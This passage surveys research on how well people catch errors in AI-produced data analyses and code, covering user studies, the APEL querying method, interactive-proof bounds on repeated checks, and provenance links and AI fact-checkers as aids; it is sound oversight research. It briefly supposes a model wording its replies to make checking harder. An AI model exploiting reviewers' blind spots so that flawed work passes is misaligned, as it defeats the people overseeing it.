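Virk and Liu suspected that reviewers missed the AI's decisions because they were buried in paragraphs, or accepted them because no alternative came to mind. They tested both ideas in a second survey, with 18 new participants and new AI analyses for the same eight requests. Each participant saw four analyses divided into steps with headings, and four that also listed two alternatives for each step. For example, mean squared error appeared beside two other measures of accuracy, with the strengths and weaknesses of each.

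Separate steps led participants to describe the AI's methods more fully, but they clearly helped with only one flaw, which was that the AI had tested a single price to answer a question about a range of prices. In the first survey, 5 of 10 people caught this flaw. With steps alone, 8 of 9 did, and with steps and alternatives, 4 of 9 did. A heading was apparently enough to make the flaw stand out, but the technical detail in the alternatives may have made it harder to notice again.

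These differences could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.13 for 8 of 9 against 4 of 9, and 0.14 for 8 of 9 against 5 of 10. The comparison with the first survey is also confounded because the AI's responses had changed.

On other tasks the alternatives seemed to help. Participants who saw them found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, by a wide margin, while those who saw only the steps found more on three. Most of the flaws found with the alternatives' help were unrelated to the alternatives themselves. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing alternatives may have prompted closer reading in general, and they call this early evidence. Neither professional experience nor time spent explained why some participants recognised an alternative as better than the AI's choice and others did not.

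The surveys support the conclusion that people like these, working from a written explanation, can't be relied on to find the flaws in an analysis even when they are looking for them. They do not show how often such people would accept a bad analysis, because participants didn't have to accept or reject any. They also give no false alarm rate, because all eight analyses were flawed and a participant who distrusted every one would have been right.

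### Reviewers with more skill

No data scientist reviewed the same eight analyses, so the surveys can't show whether the flaws were hard to find only for non-experts or for everyone. Other research suggests that skilled people also miss many errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) describes a 2004 experiment in which 65 people, with nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience on average, inspected a spreadsheet containing 15 planted errors and found 37% of them. Their detection rate was 42% for a formula that added the wrong cell, but only 15% for a number stored as text, which is nearly invisible on the screen. Automatic auditing tools detected 82% of errors of that second kind.

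Programmers reviewing AI output do slightly better. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. Language models had written the assertions, and half were wrong. One wrong assertion was for a program that reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together. It skips every pair of equal numbers, which looks like a sensible way to avoid comparing a number with itself but also misses duplicates.

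The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of the correct ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Because this experiment included correct assertions, it shows that the programmers could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, which Virk and Liu's surveys cannot show for marketers.

For database queries, *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* compared ten SQL users who had an AI query tool with ten who wrote their own queries. Both groups answered the same 12 questions from BIRD. The AI group was faster but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for the other group. With so small a sample, the gap may be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), and BIRD's faulty reference answers make both scores uncertain. Even so, the AI group submitted many wrong answers despite being able to read every query, and most of those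 errors were silent. Participants' satisfied remarks during a task did not reliably predict a correct answer either.

### How analysts go about checking

Scores like these give little idea of what reviewers do. Gu and colleagues examined this in a 2024 study of 22 professional analysts at a large software company. Thirteen could write simple programs at best, and one had never coded. The analysts could read the AI's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the original, intermediate and final tables. They did 52 reviews in total, 39 of them on analyses with one of Code Interpreter's natural errors.

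In 41 of the 52 reviews, the analysts began by looking at what the AI had done, reading its explanation or code and glancing at the tables for support. On 17 of the 31 occasions when an analyst had noticed a possible problem but not yet reached a verdict, the analyst's main focus became whether the data made sense.

Ordinary knowledge was often enough to raise a doubt. One analyst noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Another found from the product table that the AI had searched for the brand Nivea and left out Nivea Men. Familiarity with operations such as filtering, merging and averaging, which many spreadsheet users have, mattered more than knowing Python. One analyst who had never used Python worked out how to do the task in SQL, then compared those steps with the AI's explanation and the comments in its code.

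But looking at the data did not always protect people from the AI's mistake. Two analysts checked the data but relied on the AI's assumptions, which they needed to test. In the returned-items task, one analyst went through the original orders by hand but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The result matched, so the analyst accepted it. In a task about flights, the other analyst doubted the result table at first, then became more confident after comparing the data with the AI's explanation and code.

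Gu and colleagues aimed to describe behaviour and did not report a catch rate. Their analysts also had better material than Virk and Liu's marketers and a practice task with an error in it, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much professional experience helps.

### Where a review breaks down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) followed reviews from start to finish and recorded where each one failed. Unlike the marketers, all 36 participants knew some Python. Each worked with an AI agent on six short programming tasks, such as totalling members' bills. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a planted silent error in two, and had a planted error that caused a visible failure in two.

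Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own inputs and question the agent. They had to pass an automatic check before moving on. The instructions warned them that this check covered only basic functions, and all the silent errors passed it.

Participants checked a risk relevant to the task in 40 of the 71 silent-error cases with a recorded outcome. Of those 40 checks, 35 produced evidence that could expose the error, 30 led the participant to recognise it, and 26 led to a fix. Participants fixed two more errors by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39% of the 71 cases. The table shows where all 71 cases ended.

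| Where the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| After the compulsory automatic check alone | 6 |
| After a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| After a check of a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| With revealing evidence that the participant did not recognise | 5 |
| With an error recognised but not fixed | 4 |
| With a fix after a relevant check | 26 |
| With a fix by another route | 2 |

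A manager reviewing an analysis can reject it without repairing it, so the recognition rate is closer to a catch rate than the 39% is. Participants recognised the error in 32 cases (45%), counting the two fixes by other routes. The exact numbers at each stage depend on how the researchers interpreted participants' messages and tests. A second person coded about a quarter of that material and agreed with the original coding 75% of the time.

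In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A person could rerun the supplied example, ask the agent to check its work, and test a cancelled charge without discovering the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

Participants caught the billing error 75% of the time, but they caught the error in a task about class timetables only 8% of the time. In that task, the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. The overall catch rate of 39% therefore depends as much on which six errors the researchers planted as on the people looking for them.

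Participants who rated themselves as more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediates 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the error. In 79% of the cases where the error remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people caught the error and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Working carefully may have helped people find errors, or the extra time may have gone into fixing errors they had already found.

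Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Their success with silent errors then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were more often relevant and they recognised more of the errors, though they were no more likely to make an extra check. Practice may explain part of the gain.

A visible failure may have a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it only weakly suggests that one good result is enough to make reviewers relax. If further studies find the same effect, experiments that warn participants repeatedly will probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work.

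### Three explanations for missed errors

A reviewer may miss an error because they lack the knowledge to see it, because they have the knowledge but don't apply it, or because they never get the evidence that would reveal it. Training or a different reviewer could supply the missing knowledge. A well-placed question might be enough to get a reviewer to apply what they know. A reviewer who lacks evidence needs the right table, chart or test result.

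Lack of knowledge explains some misses, but it can't explain all of them. The better programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught more errors, and the marketer who wanted to reverse the training and testing shares did not understand what they were for. However, self-described advanced programmers still left 43% of the silent errors in place, and several of the experts in Ma and colleagues' study handed in models with label leakage.

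Virk and Liu favour the second explanation, that the marketers struggled to apply ordinary expertise or critical thinking in an unfamiliar technical setting. Someone in marketing surely knows that holidays affect sales, and that testing only $1,000 reveals little about the rest of a range from $800 to $1,200. The result for separate steps gives this account some support, because the headings taught readers nothing new about pricing. Some participants also seemed unwilling to engage with the method and asked for visual summaries and recommendations instead. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Such disengagement is partly a matter of motivation, and a manager with a budget at risk might try harder.

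The strongest evidence for the third explanation comes from the same programming study. In 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained, the participant never produced anything that could have exposed it. Virk and Liu's marketers could not have done so, because they had no table or chart and no way to run the model at another price. Their results therefore depend partly on the material they were given, as well as on the marketers themselves.

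Access to the data doesn't always solve this. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, one scientist wanted to check whether the AI had drawn cell boundaries correctly, which required seeing the cells in the tissue image. The agent returned fixed plots and counts, which the scientist said were no use. The scientist went back to a separate image viewer and had a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Three more of the ten participants also turned to that viewer to inspect their data or results. All four knew what evidence they needed and had the skill to get it elsewhere.

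Sometimes the AI provides the information needed to catch its mistake without being asked. In one of Gu and colleagues' tasks, the assistant stated its assumption that a column headed "2021" held each hotel's ranking for that year, but the column held a yes-or-no marker. Two analysts spotted the mistake from the assistant's interpretation of the data. Analysts often noticed errors faster when the assistant stated its assumptions clearly.

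The explanations overlap because thinking of a revealing test takes some knowledge, though it need not be technical. A billing clerk who has never programmed could say that a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund should leave nothing to pay, and would only need someone or something to run the test. The timetable error is harder to catch because the reviewer has to wonder what happens when one class ends at ten o'clock and the next begins at the same time.

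To tell whether reviewers lack knowledge or fail to apply it, an experimenter would have to test that knowledge separately, for example by asking marketers what causes peaks in TV sales before showing them any analysis. A marketer who answers "holidays" and then approves an analysis that ignores them had the knowledge but did not use it. Virk and Liu did not ask such questions, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

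## Replacing code with questions a non-expert can answer

People who cannot read a query may still know what it should return for a few rows, but they may not think of a test that would expose a mistake. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, APEL, that finds such tests automatically and asks the person only for the right output. Its purpose was to produce training data for text-to-SQL systems without hiring programmers, but a reviewer deciding between possible versions of an analysis faces much the same problem.

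### From a query to a small table

APEL goes through five steps for each question about a database:

1. A language model writes many candidate queries. The more often it writes a query, the higher that query's starting probability.
2. A search program looks for a tiny database on which the candidates return different outputs.
3. The person sees the question, the tiny database and up to six outputs in random order, and picks the right output or "none of the above".
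4. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the candidates that return the chosen output and lowers that of the others.
5. The process repeats, for at most three rounds per person, and stops early once one candidate's probability passes 0.9.

The language model was Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of 2021 (the later coding agent has the same name). Zhong and colleagues sampled 4,000 queries for each question, grouped those that gave identical results on 1,000 random databases, and kept the 16 most common groups. Their prompts included expert-written queries for the same database, which is relevant to whether APEL counts as a sandwiching experiment.

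One of their examples is a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A candidate query lists the first names of dog owners and the first names of cat owners, then returns the names that are on both lists. This sounds right, and even an expert could easily miss the flaw when reading the code. It is plain in a table with two rows:

| Student | Pet |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | Dog |
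| Alice Smith | Cat |

The faulty query returns "Alice", although neither Alice has both pets. A correct query returns an empty result, so a person who picks that result rejects the faulty query without seeing it.

A table in which every student had a different first name would hide this error. APEL prefers such tables when the real data has no repeated names, because unusual patterns confuse people. It allows repeats only if it can't otherwise find a table that separates the candidates. The tutorial also told participants that two people can share a name.

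### How an answer changes the probabilities

Let *s* be a candidate query, *i* the tiny database, *s*(*i*) the output of the query on that database, and *r* the person's answer. The update is

*p*(*s* | *r*) ∝ *p*(*s*) × *p*(*r* | *s*(*i*))

The first factor on the right is the candidate's probability before the answer. The second is the chance that the person would give this answer if *s* were the correct query. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

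Suppose three candidates start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On the tiny database, the second and third return the same output, and the first returns a different one. The person is right 90% of the time and picks the output of the second and third candidates.

| Candidate | Before | Chance of this answer if the candidate is correct | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
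| Second | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.50, so dividing each by 0.50 gives the last column. The candidate the model originally ranked first is now last, but it keeps some probability because the person may have made a mistake. If a second table separates the second candidate from the other two, and the person picks that candidate's output, its probability rises to 0.91 and the questions stop.

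This calculation treats the two answers as independent evidence. A person who has misunderstood the question may well get both wrong for the same reason, and then 0.91 is far too high.

APEL chooses each table by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty on average. It measures uncertainty as entropy, *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*), and computes

IG(*i*) = *H*(*p*) − E[*H*(*p* after the answer)]

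In the example, the entropy starts at 1.49 bits. It falls to 1.34 if the person picks the output shared by the second and third candidates, and to 0.57 if they pick the first candidate's output. Each answer has a 50% chance, so the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. The gain would be a full bit if the person never made mistakes. It would be zero for a table on which all the candidates return the same output.

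The most informative database might be enormous, so APEL considers only those with at most 30 records. It generates large random databases, using values from real data so that they look natural, and keeps the most informative one. It then deletes a random 5% of the records at a time, retrying up to 20 times if a deletion loses information. This could take several minutes, so Zhong and colleagues computed the databases for their study in advance.

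### What the non-programmers achieved

The participants were 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used SQL. After watching a 12-minute video, they worked on 240 questions from Spider, with tables that averaged about eight records. An average of 2.5 students worked on each Spider question, and each student answered about two multiple-choice questions on it.

The table shows the percentage of Spider questions for which each method chose a correct query. The ceiling is the percentage for which at least one of Codex's 16 candidate queries was correct.

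| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's first choice | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| APEL, one student | 75 | 71 | 65 | 49 | 67 |
| APEL, all students' answers | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Spider's original experts | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| Ceiling | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

The students' pooled answers closed 16 of the 29 points between Codex's first choice and the ceiling. The pooled version estimated each student's reliability from how often they agreed with the other students and with Codex. The 67% for one student is more relevant to someone reviewing an analysis alone, although that version simply eliminated every candidate that conflicted with the student's answers. On easy questions, one student did slightly worse than Codex alone.

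Individual answers were right only 72% of the time. In a simulation on 524 questions with an annotator who made no mistakes, APEL reached 91% against a ceiling of 94%, so a lack of good tables probably explains little of the students' 13-point shortfall from their own ceiling. Mistakes and ambiguous questions are more likely causes.

The tie with the experts needs some care. Two of the researchers built a new answer key by working through the 240 questions in APEL themselves, and corrected 61 of Spider's answers. The experts' 75% is therefore just the share of their answers that the researchers left alone. The key may also miss errors that APEL's tables do not reveal. Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections, however, and many of the mistakes are easy to recognise once someone points them out:

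- **Ties:** asked for the youngest person, the query returns one name even if two people are equally young.
- **Missing zeros:** asked for the number of concerts each singer gave, the query leaves out singers who gave none.
- **Unexpected values:** asked how many countries are republics, the query counts "Republic" but not "Federal Republic".
- **Misread columns:** asked which recording company is the oldest, the query finds the company that records the oldest orchestra.

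Some of these were conventions as much as mistakes. Spider had favored short queries because they were easier for the models of 2018 to learn. The experts also worked without candidates from Codex.

The students received a little help that an ordinary reviewer would not get. If their final answer to a question conflicted with Spider's, the interface asked why they had not chosen Spider's answer. By then they could no longer change their answer, but seeing Spider's may have taught them something for later questions.

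### Where the method fails

For 12% of the questions, and 31% of the extra-hard ones, none of Codex's candidates was correct, so no answers could have led to the right query. Going from 16 to 32 candidates raised the share of questions with a correct candidate only from 94% to 95%, judged by Spider's original answers. A person can object by choosing "none of the above", but APEL does not write a new query in response. For the question about the oldest recording company, the right response was that the database didn't contain the answer, but APEL had no such option, as one participant pointed out in a comment.

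It is worse if all the candidates make the same mistake, because then nothing prompts the person to object. In the returned-items example, a table with one returned order for three units would distinguish candidates that count units from those that count products. But if every candidate adds up the units, they all return 3, so APEL doesn't ask about that step.

Chan and Cotterell (2026) prove a more general result about this kind of questioning in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*. Their procedure asks for the correct output on chosen inputs, discards every program that gives a different output, and stops when one group of equivalent programs holds more than half the probability. It returns the wrong group exactly when some group that started with more probability than the right one matches every answer given. If the model starts with 60% of its probability on a wrong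 program, the procedure returns that program without asking any questions.

The number of questions depends on the probability the model initially assigns to the right program. If the group containing that program starts with probability *P*, no more than half, and each answer is guaranteed to give at least γ bits of information, the procedure needs at most (1/γ) log₂(1/(2*P*)) questions, rounded down, plus one. For a group that starts at 1 in 64, the limit is six questions at one bit each, or eleven at half a bit. These limits assume that every answer is correct. On CodeARC, a benchmark that requires inferring a hidden program from its inputs and outputs, the method improved accuracy by up to 22 points over a language-model agent. A computer supplied the answers in those tests. Chan and Cotterell found that badly calibrated starting probabilities limited the method's accuracy.

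APEL's students had trouble with ambiguous questions because other people had written them. One question asked how many friends Kyle has, in a database with two Kyles. Another asked for properties that are "either houses or apartments with more than 1 room", where the room limit might or might not apply to houses. Managers reviewing an answer to their own question have an advantage because they know what they meant, and choosing between outputs may help them notice that they left something out.

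Small tables can still be hard work. Some required students to add six-digit numbers or average eight nine-digit ones. Others were inconsistent. In one, sorting people by birthday gave a different order from sorting them by age. Students also complained of boredom, which matters if reviewers are supposed to do this regularly.

Some differences between queries are hard to show in a table that makes sense to a reader. *SpotIt* and similar tools search for small databases on which two queries return different results. In one example from *SpotIt* (2025), the database that exposes a faulty reference query contains a single patient, whose birthday is 1 January 1000 and whose diagnosis is a placeholder number. This is enough for a programmer, but a clinician might wonder what it means. In *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026), 16 of 1,111 pairs of differing queries differed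 because their output could change from one run to the next, usually because they sorted rows by a column with ties.

The method is least suitable for statistical work. Nobody can tell from eight rows what a sales forecast should be. Choosing between outputs also gives little help in spotting label leakage or an analysis that ignores holidays, because the reviewer has to question the approach itself to find those errors.

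### Later systems for data work

Later systems keep APEL's idea of asking the most informative question but change what the person sees. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, Qiu (2025) keeps a probability distribution over possible queries and uses expected information gain to choose questions about individual clauses. Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026) object in *PleaSQLarify* that this ignores whether differently written queries do the same thing. Their system groups queries by what they do, then shows the user the feature that best separates the groups.

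Chan and colleagues give a good reason to focus on ambiguity. In an earlier dataset of 2,459 conversations in which people asked SQL experts for simple queries, 31.9% included a request that needed clarifying. In their study, the system helped 12 participants notice interpretations they had not considered. *ARCS* (2026) compared structured questions with ordinary conversation in a smaller study, but all eight participants regularly analysed data, so they may not resemble people who never do.

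Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, argue that working out the right output for a specific table is tedious and error-prone. Their system, Socrates, instead asks users how the program should behave in general. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, it asks whether the result should have one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. On 157 tasks, 80 of them table transformations, Socrates always found the intended program, while earlier methods failed on up to 36%. People answered its questions 38% more accurately than questions that asked them to supply an output.

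Socrates chooses questions by how many programs they would eliminate in the worst case, with a penalty for complicated questions. If the largest group of programs sharing an answer makes up 40% of those remaining, any answer will eliminate at least 60%. But one wrong answer can permanently rule out the right program, whereas in APEL it only lowers that program's probability. GPT-4o translates the questions into ordinary language without a formal check, a risk that Barnaby and colleagues consider negligible. Like APEL, Socrates can only find a program that is among its candidates.

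In *SQLucid* (2024), non-experts instead read a plain-language description of each step of a query, inspect the intermediate results and edit any step that looks wrong. They can object to something that no alternative query would have revealed, but they have to notice it first.

### Asking before the work begins

All these methods start from a fairly specific request. The website-building project of Zhou and colleagues uses small choices for much vaguer requests, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". In their method, Scalable Interactive Oversight, the user answers questions before the AI builds anything, when a misunderstanding is still easy to correct.

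An AI agent divides the request into a tree whose main branches are the product overview, core functions, technical requirements (such as speed and compatibility), business rules and user experience. At the end of each branch, it asks the user to select or rank options. The user can also reply that they don't care or don't know. The agent summarises the answers as preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. Once every branch is complete, a model turns the preferences into a requirements document.

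Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 cases based on real websites. For each case, a language model wrote a requirements document for the site, and this document served as the user's hidden intention. Another language model judged whether the new document satisfied each of these requirements, and the score is the share it satisfied.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Ordinary conversation | Tree of choices |
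|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's rise from 0.359 to 0.554. This is the most favorable comparison, because ordinary conversation had made Gemini's documents worse than no conversation. Compared with the coding tool, the gain is 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude. The 54% is also hard to reconcile with the scores for the five parts of the document. Their simple average rises from 0.40 to 0.53, a gain of 31%, and only one part improves by as much as the overall score.

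The users in these tests were simulated by DeepSeek-R1, which could read the hidden requirements document and so had far more detailed requirements than most people with a vague idea for a website. It gave the same answer as people on 67.7% of 272 test items, which is fairly close to the 72.2% rate at which two people agreed with each other. But Claude and GPT-5 couldn't play the part because they would not say that they didn't know or didn't care. This suggests that a simulated non-expert's ignorance depends heavily on the model used.

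Only one real non-expert took part, working on ten cases with requirements provided in advance. Scores rose as this person answered more questions. In one exchange, about a tool for monitoring a website's speed, the person accepted the model's recommendation on two of three questions. This may be sensible when the options are unfamiliar, but it leaves those decisions to the model.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the questioning agent by penalizing it whenever a simulated user said "don't care". The score rose only from about 0.53 to 0.54, or to 0.56 when they added rewards based on the hidden requirements. They warn that the method may amplify an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal, and that it is not meant for safety-critical work.

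For data analysis, this approach would help more with the specification gap than with the verification gap. A non-expert's answers could establish what "items" means in a request, but not whether the finished code counted them correctly.

### When repeated checks add up

A reviewer who checks a finished analysis a little at a time needs to know when to stop. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, offers a mathematical answer that borrows from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In this setting, both the reviewer and the model may make mistakes.

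Three numbers describe each check:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the reviewer carries it out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the reviewer does carry it out correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model supplies what the check requires.

A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), even if every botched check results in a pass. The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it after *n* passes. If the three numbers stay the same throughout, the two error bounds are:

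- The chance of accepting a false claim is at most (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))^*n*.
- The chance of accepting a true claim is at least (*ac*)^*n*.

The first bound holds however the model adapts its replies. More checks lower both numbers, so a longer review protects better against false claims but gives less assurance that a true one will survive. A series of weak checks is sufficient if it meets both targets and the reviewer has time to complete it.

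Suppose each check would expose a wrong analysis half the time, the model always supplies what is needed, and the reviewer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong analysis. A reviewer who carries out 98% of checks correctly must require five passed checks, and a correct analysis has at least a 90% chance of passing them all. At 72%, the rate at which APEL's students answered correctly, the reviewer must require seven, and a correct analysis is guaranteed only a 10% chance of passing. Because the rule rejects an analysis at the first failed check, a single reviewer mistake can reject a correct one. APEL tolerates mistakes better because a wrong answer only shifts the probabilities, but it offers no comparable guarantee against accepting a wrong query.

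In theory, several small checks can work better than one thorough check. In one worked example, a model claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 grids of numbers. Redoing the multiplication correctly would show whether the result is right, but the paper assumes that a reviewer manages this only 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong result. Five quick tests with random numbers, each with at least a 50% chance of exposing an error, reduce that chance to at most 3.3% and still accept a correct result at least 91% of the time. The advantage depends on the assumed difficulty of the full calculation. If it is half as demanding, one thorough check also meets the targets for rejecting wrong results and accepting correct ones.

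In another example, each additional check adds very little assurance. A conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements, and the reviewer checks one at random. If only one requirement is violated, each check has a 1% chance of picking it. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, it takes 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%. If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on the model's answers, it takes 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of finding anything. A correct schedule would have almost no guaranteed chance of passing so many checks. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far more sensible.

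Checking random rows of a data analysis likewise works well for finding a mistake that affects half the rows, but poorly for finding one that affects one customer in a thousand. If the supplied example cannot reveal an error, rerunning it, as many of Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers did, gives no evidence that the error is absent, however often the reviewer repeats it. The same is true of asking the model whether it is sure.

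Justifying the three numbers is the hardest part in practice. For the schedule, *q* follows from the complete list of requirements and the random draw, but few analyses come with a complete list of everything that could be wrong. The reviewer's reliability, *c*, has to hold even if the model words its replies to make checking harder, so an average success rate such as the students' 72% does not establish it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc tested no human reviewers and assumed the reliability figures in their examples.

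## Explanations, traceable claims and AI critics as help for the reviewer

When small tables don't help, as with a sales forecast, the reviewer has to judge the analysis itself. Designers have tried to make this easier by linking figures to the steps behind them, summarising or rearranging the AI's account of its work, and adding a second AI that looks for faults. These aids require different skills, and some make people more confident without making them better at catching errors.

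### Linking each number to its steps

Chatbot answers often contain figures that the reader can't interpret exactly. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a product manager who asks Google's Gemini where international mobile shoppers run into trouble. Gemini replies that 31.3% of users in South Africa leave between putting an item in the cart and starting to check out. The 31.3% could be a share of all South African mobile visitors, or only of those who put something in the cart.

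The answer is in the Python code, which the manager can't read. Gemini took the 67.3% of these visitors who added an item and subtracted the 36% who reached the checkout, so the 31.3% figure is a share of all visitors. Among those who added an item, 47% left before the checkout (31.3 ÷ 67.3).

Law and colleagues built a chatbot that links each figure to its source. The AI does its calculations with a fixed set of operations, such as filtering visits by country or counting how many visitors reach each stage of a purchase. The system stores the steps and results in a table, and each figure in the answer links to a cell in it. A reader who hovers over "31.3%" sees the filters, stages and subtraction behind it. Following these steps takes no knowledge of Python, but the reader has to understand what a filter does and know which visitors the question was about.

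The researchers tested these linked steps, which they call citations, in two online experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. Participants rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In each experiment, 30 people saw only the statements, 30 saw them with Python code and its printed output, and 30 saw them with the citations.

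All ten statements were correct in the first experiment. In the second, four contained planted errors. Two of these misreported a correct result, for example by turning a ratio of 1,844 into "over 2,000". The other two left out a filter, so a figure for all ages appeared as a figure for people aged 45 to 70.

| Average rating | Statements only | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: ten correct statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
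| Second experiment: six correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment: four wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements couldn't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Citations lowered the ratings of wrong statements by 2.2 points compared with code and by 3.8 points compared with no help. Law and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but based on their averages and standard deviations, these differences are about 1.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in presentation.

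The likely reason is that the interface also coloured the errors. In the second experiment, each wrong figure in a statement was shown in red, as was the conflicting step beside it. Correct figures were never red, so a participant could have rated all ten statements well by looking only at the colours. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a perfectly reliable flag at least as much as the value of seeing the steps. A real automatic checker would sometimes flag a correct figure or pass a wrong one. Separating the two effects would require one group that sees the steps without the red and another that sees the red without the steps.

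In the first experiment, which had no red flags, citations raised ratings no more than code did. Of the 30 people who saw code, 17 had never programmed or were beginners, so some of them may have just found it reassuring to see code. But in the second experiment, code also made people more doubtful of the wrong statements. The printed output probably helped, since people can compare 1,844 with 2,000 without knowing how to program.

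These ratings are not decisions, so they don't provide a catch rate or a false alarm rate. Participants in the second experiment ranged from beginners in data analysis (26 people) to advanced or expert analysts (31). The researchers did not compare results by expertise, so it is unclear whether citations help beginners, who need them most.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating evidence from flags, though its task was fact-checking. Lay raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used agreement among the valid runs as its confidence.

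The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The main comparison of different kinds of help uses these 280 sentences, so the raters often saw help from a fact-checker that had reached the wrong verdict.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, worked either unaided or with one of nine versions of the fact-checker's output. Only the version that showed the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. Raters who saw it were right 73.3% of the time, which is four percentage points above the paper's overall figure for unaided raters, or six above the figure implied by its more detailed results.

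The detailed results explain why this version worked:

- **When the fact-checker was right**, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to 86%.
- **When the fact-checker was wrong**, raters with the quotations did about as well as unaided raters (64.0% and 61.5%). Those who also saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unaided raters.

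The gains and losses from showing raters a verdict roughly cancelled out, even though the instructions had warned that it could be wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among 416 raters, who corrected the AI's errors less often with help, even when their overall accuracy rose. In Jain and colleagues' study, neither search results without selected quotations nor a pair of opposing AI arguments made much difference, and raters may have ignored both.

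In a later round, after the same pool of raters had gained experience, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7%. Even the quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made raters less accurate.

Dividing the work between the AI and people gave the best overall result. The researchers kept the AI's verdict where it was confident and used a majority vote of several people for the other 280 sentences. Accuracy was 89.3% when the voters worked unaided and 91.3% when they saw the quotations. Practice may explain part of that difference, because the group that saw the quotations could include people from earlier rounds, and more experienced raters later reached 90.3% without help.

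In a data analysis, the equivalent of a quotation is an intermediate table or the few rows behind a total, but these are harder to use. Anyone can see when a web page gives a different date from the sentence that cites it, but only someone who knows which orders belong in a table of filtered orders can spot a mistake there.

### Summaries of what the agent did

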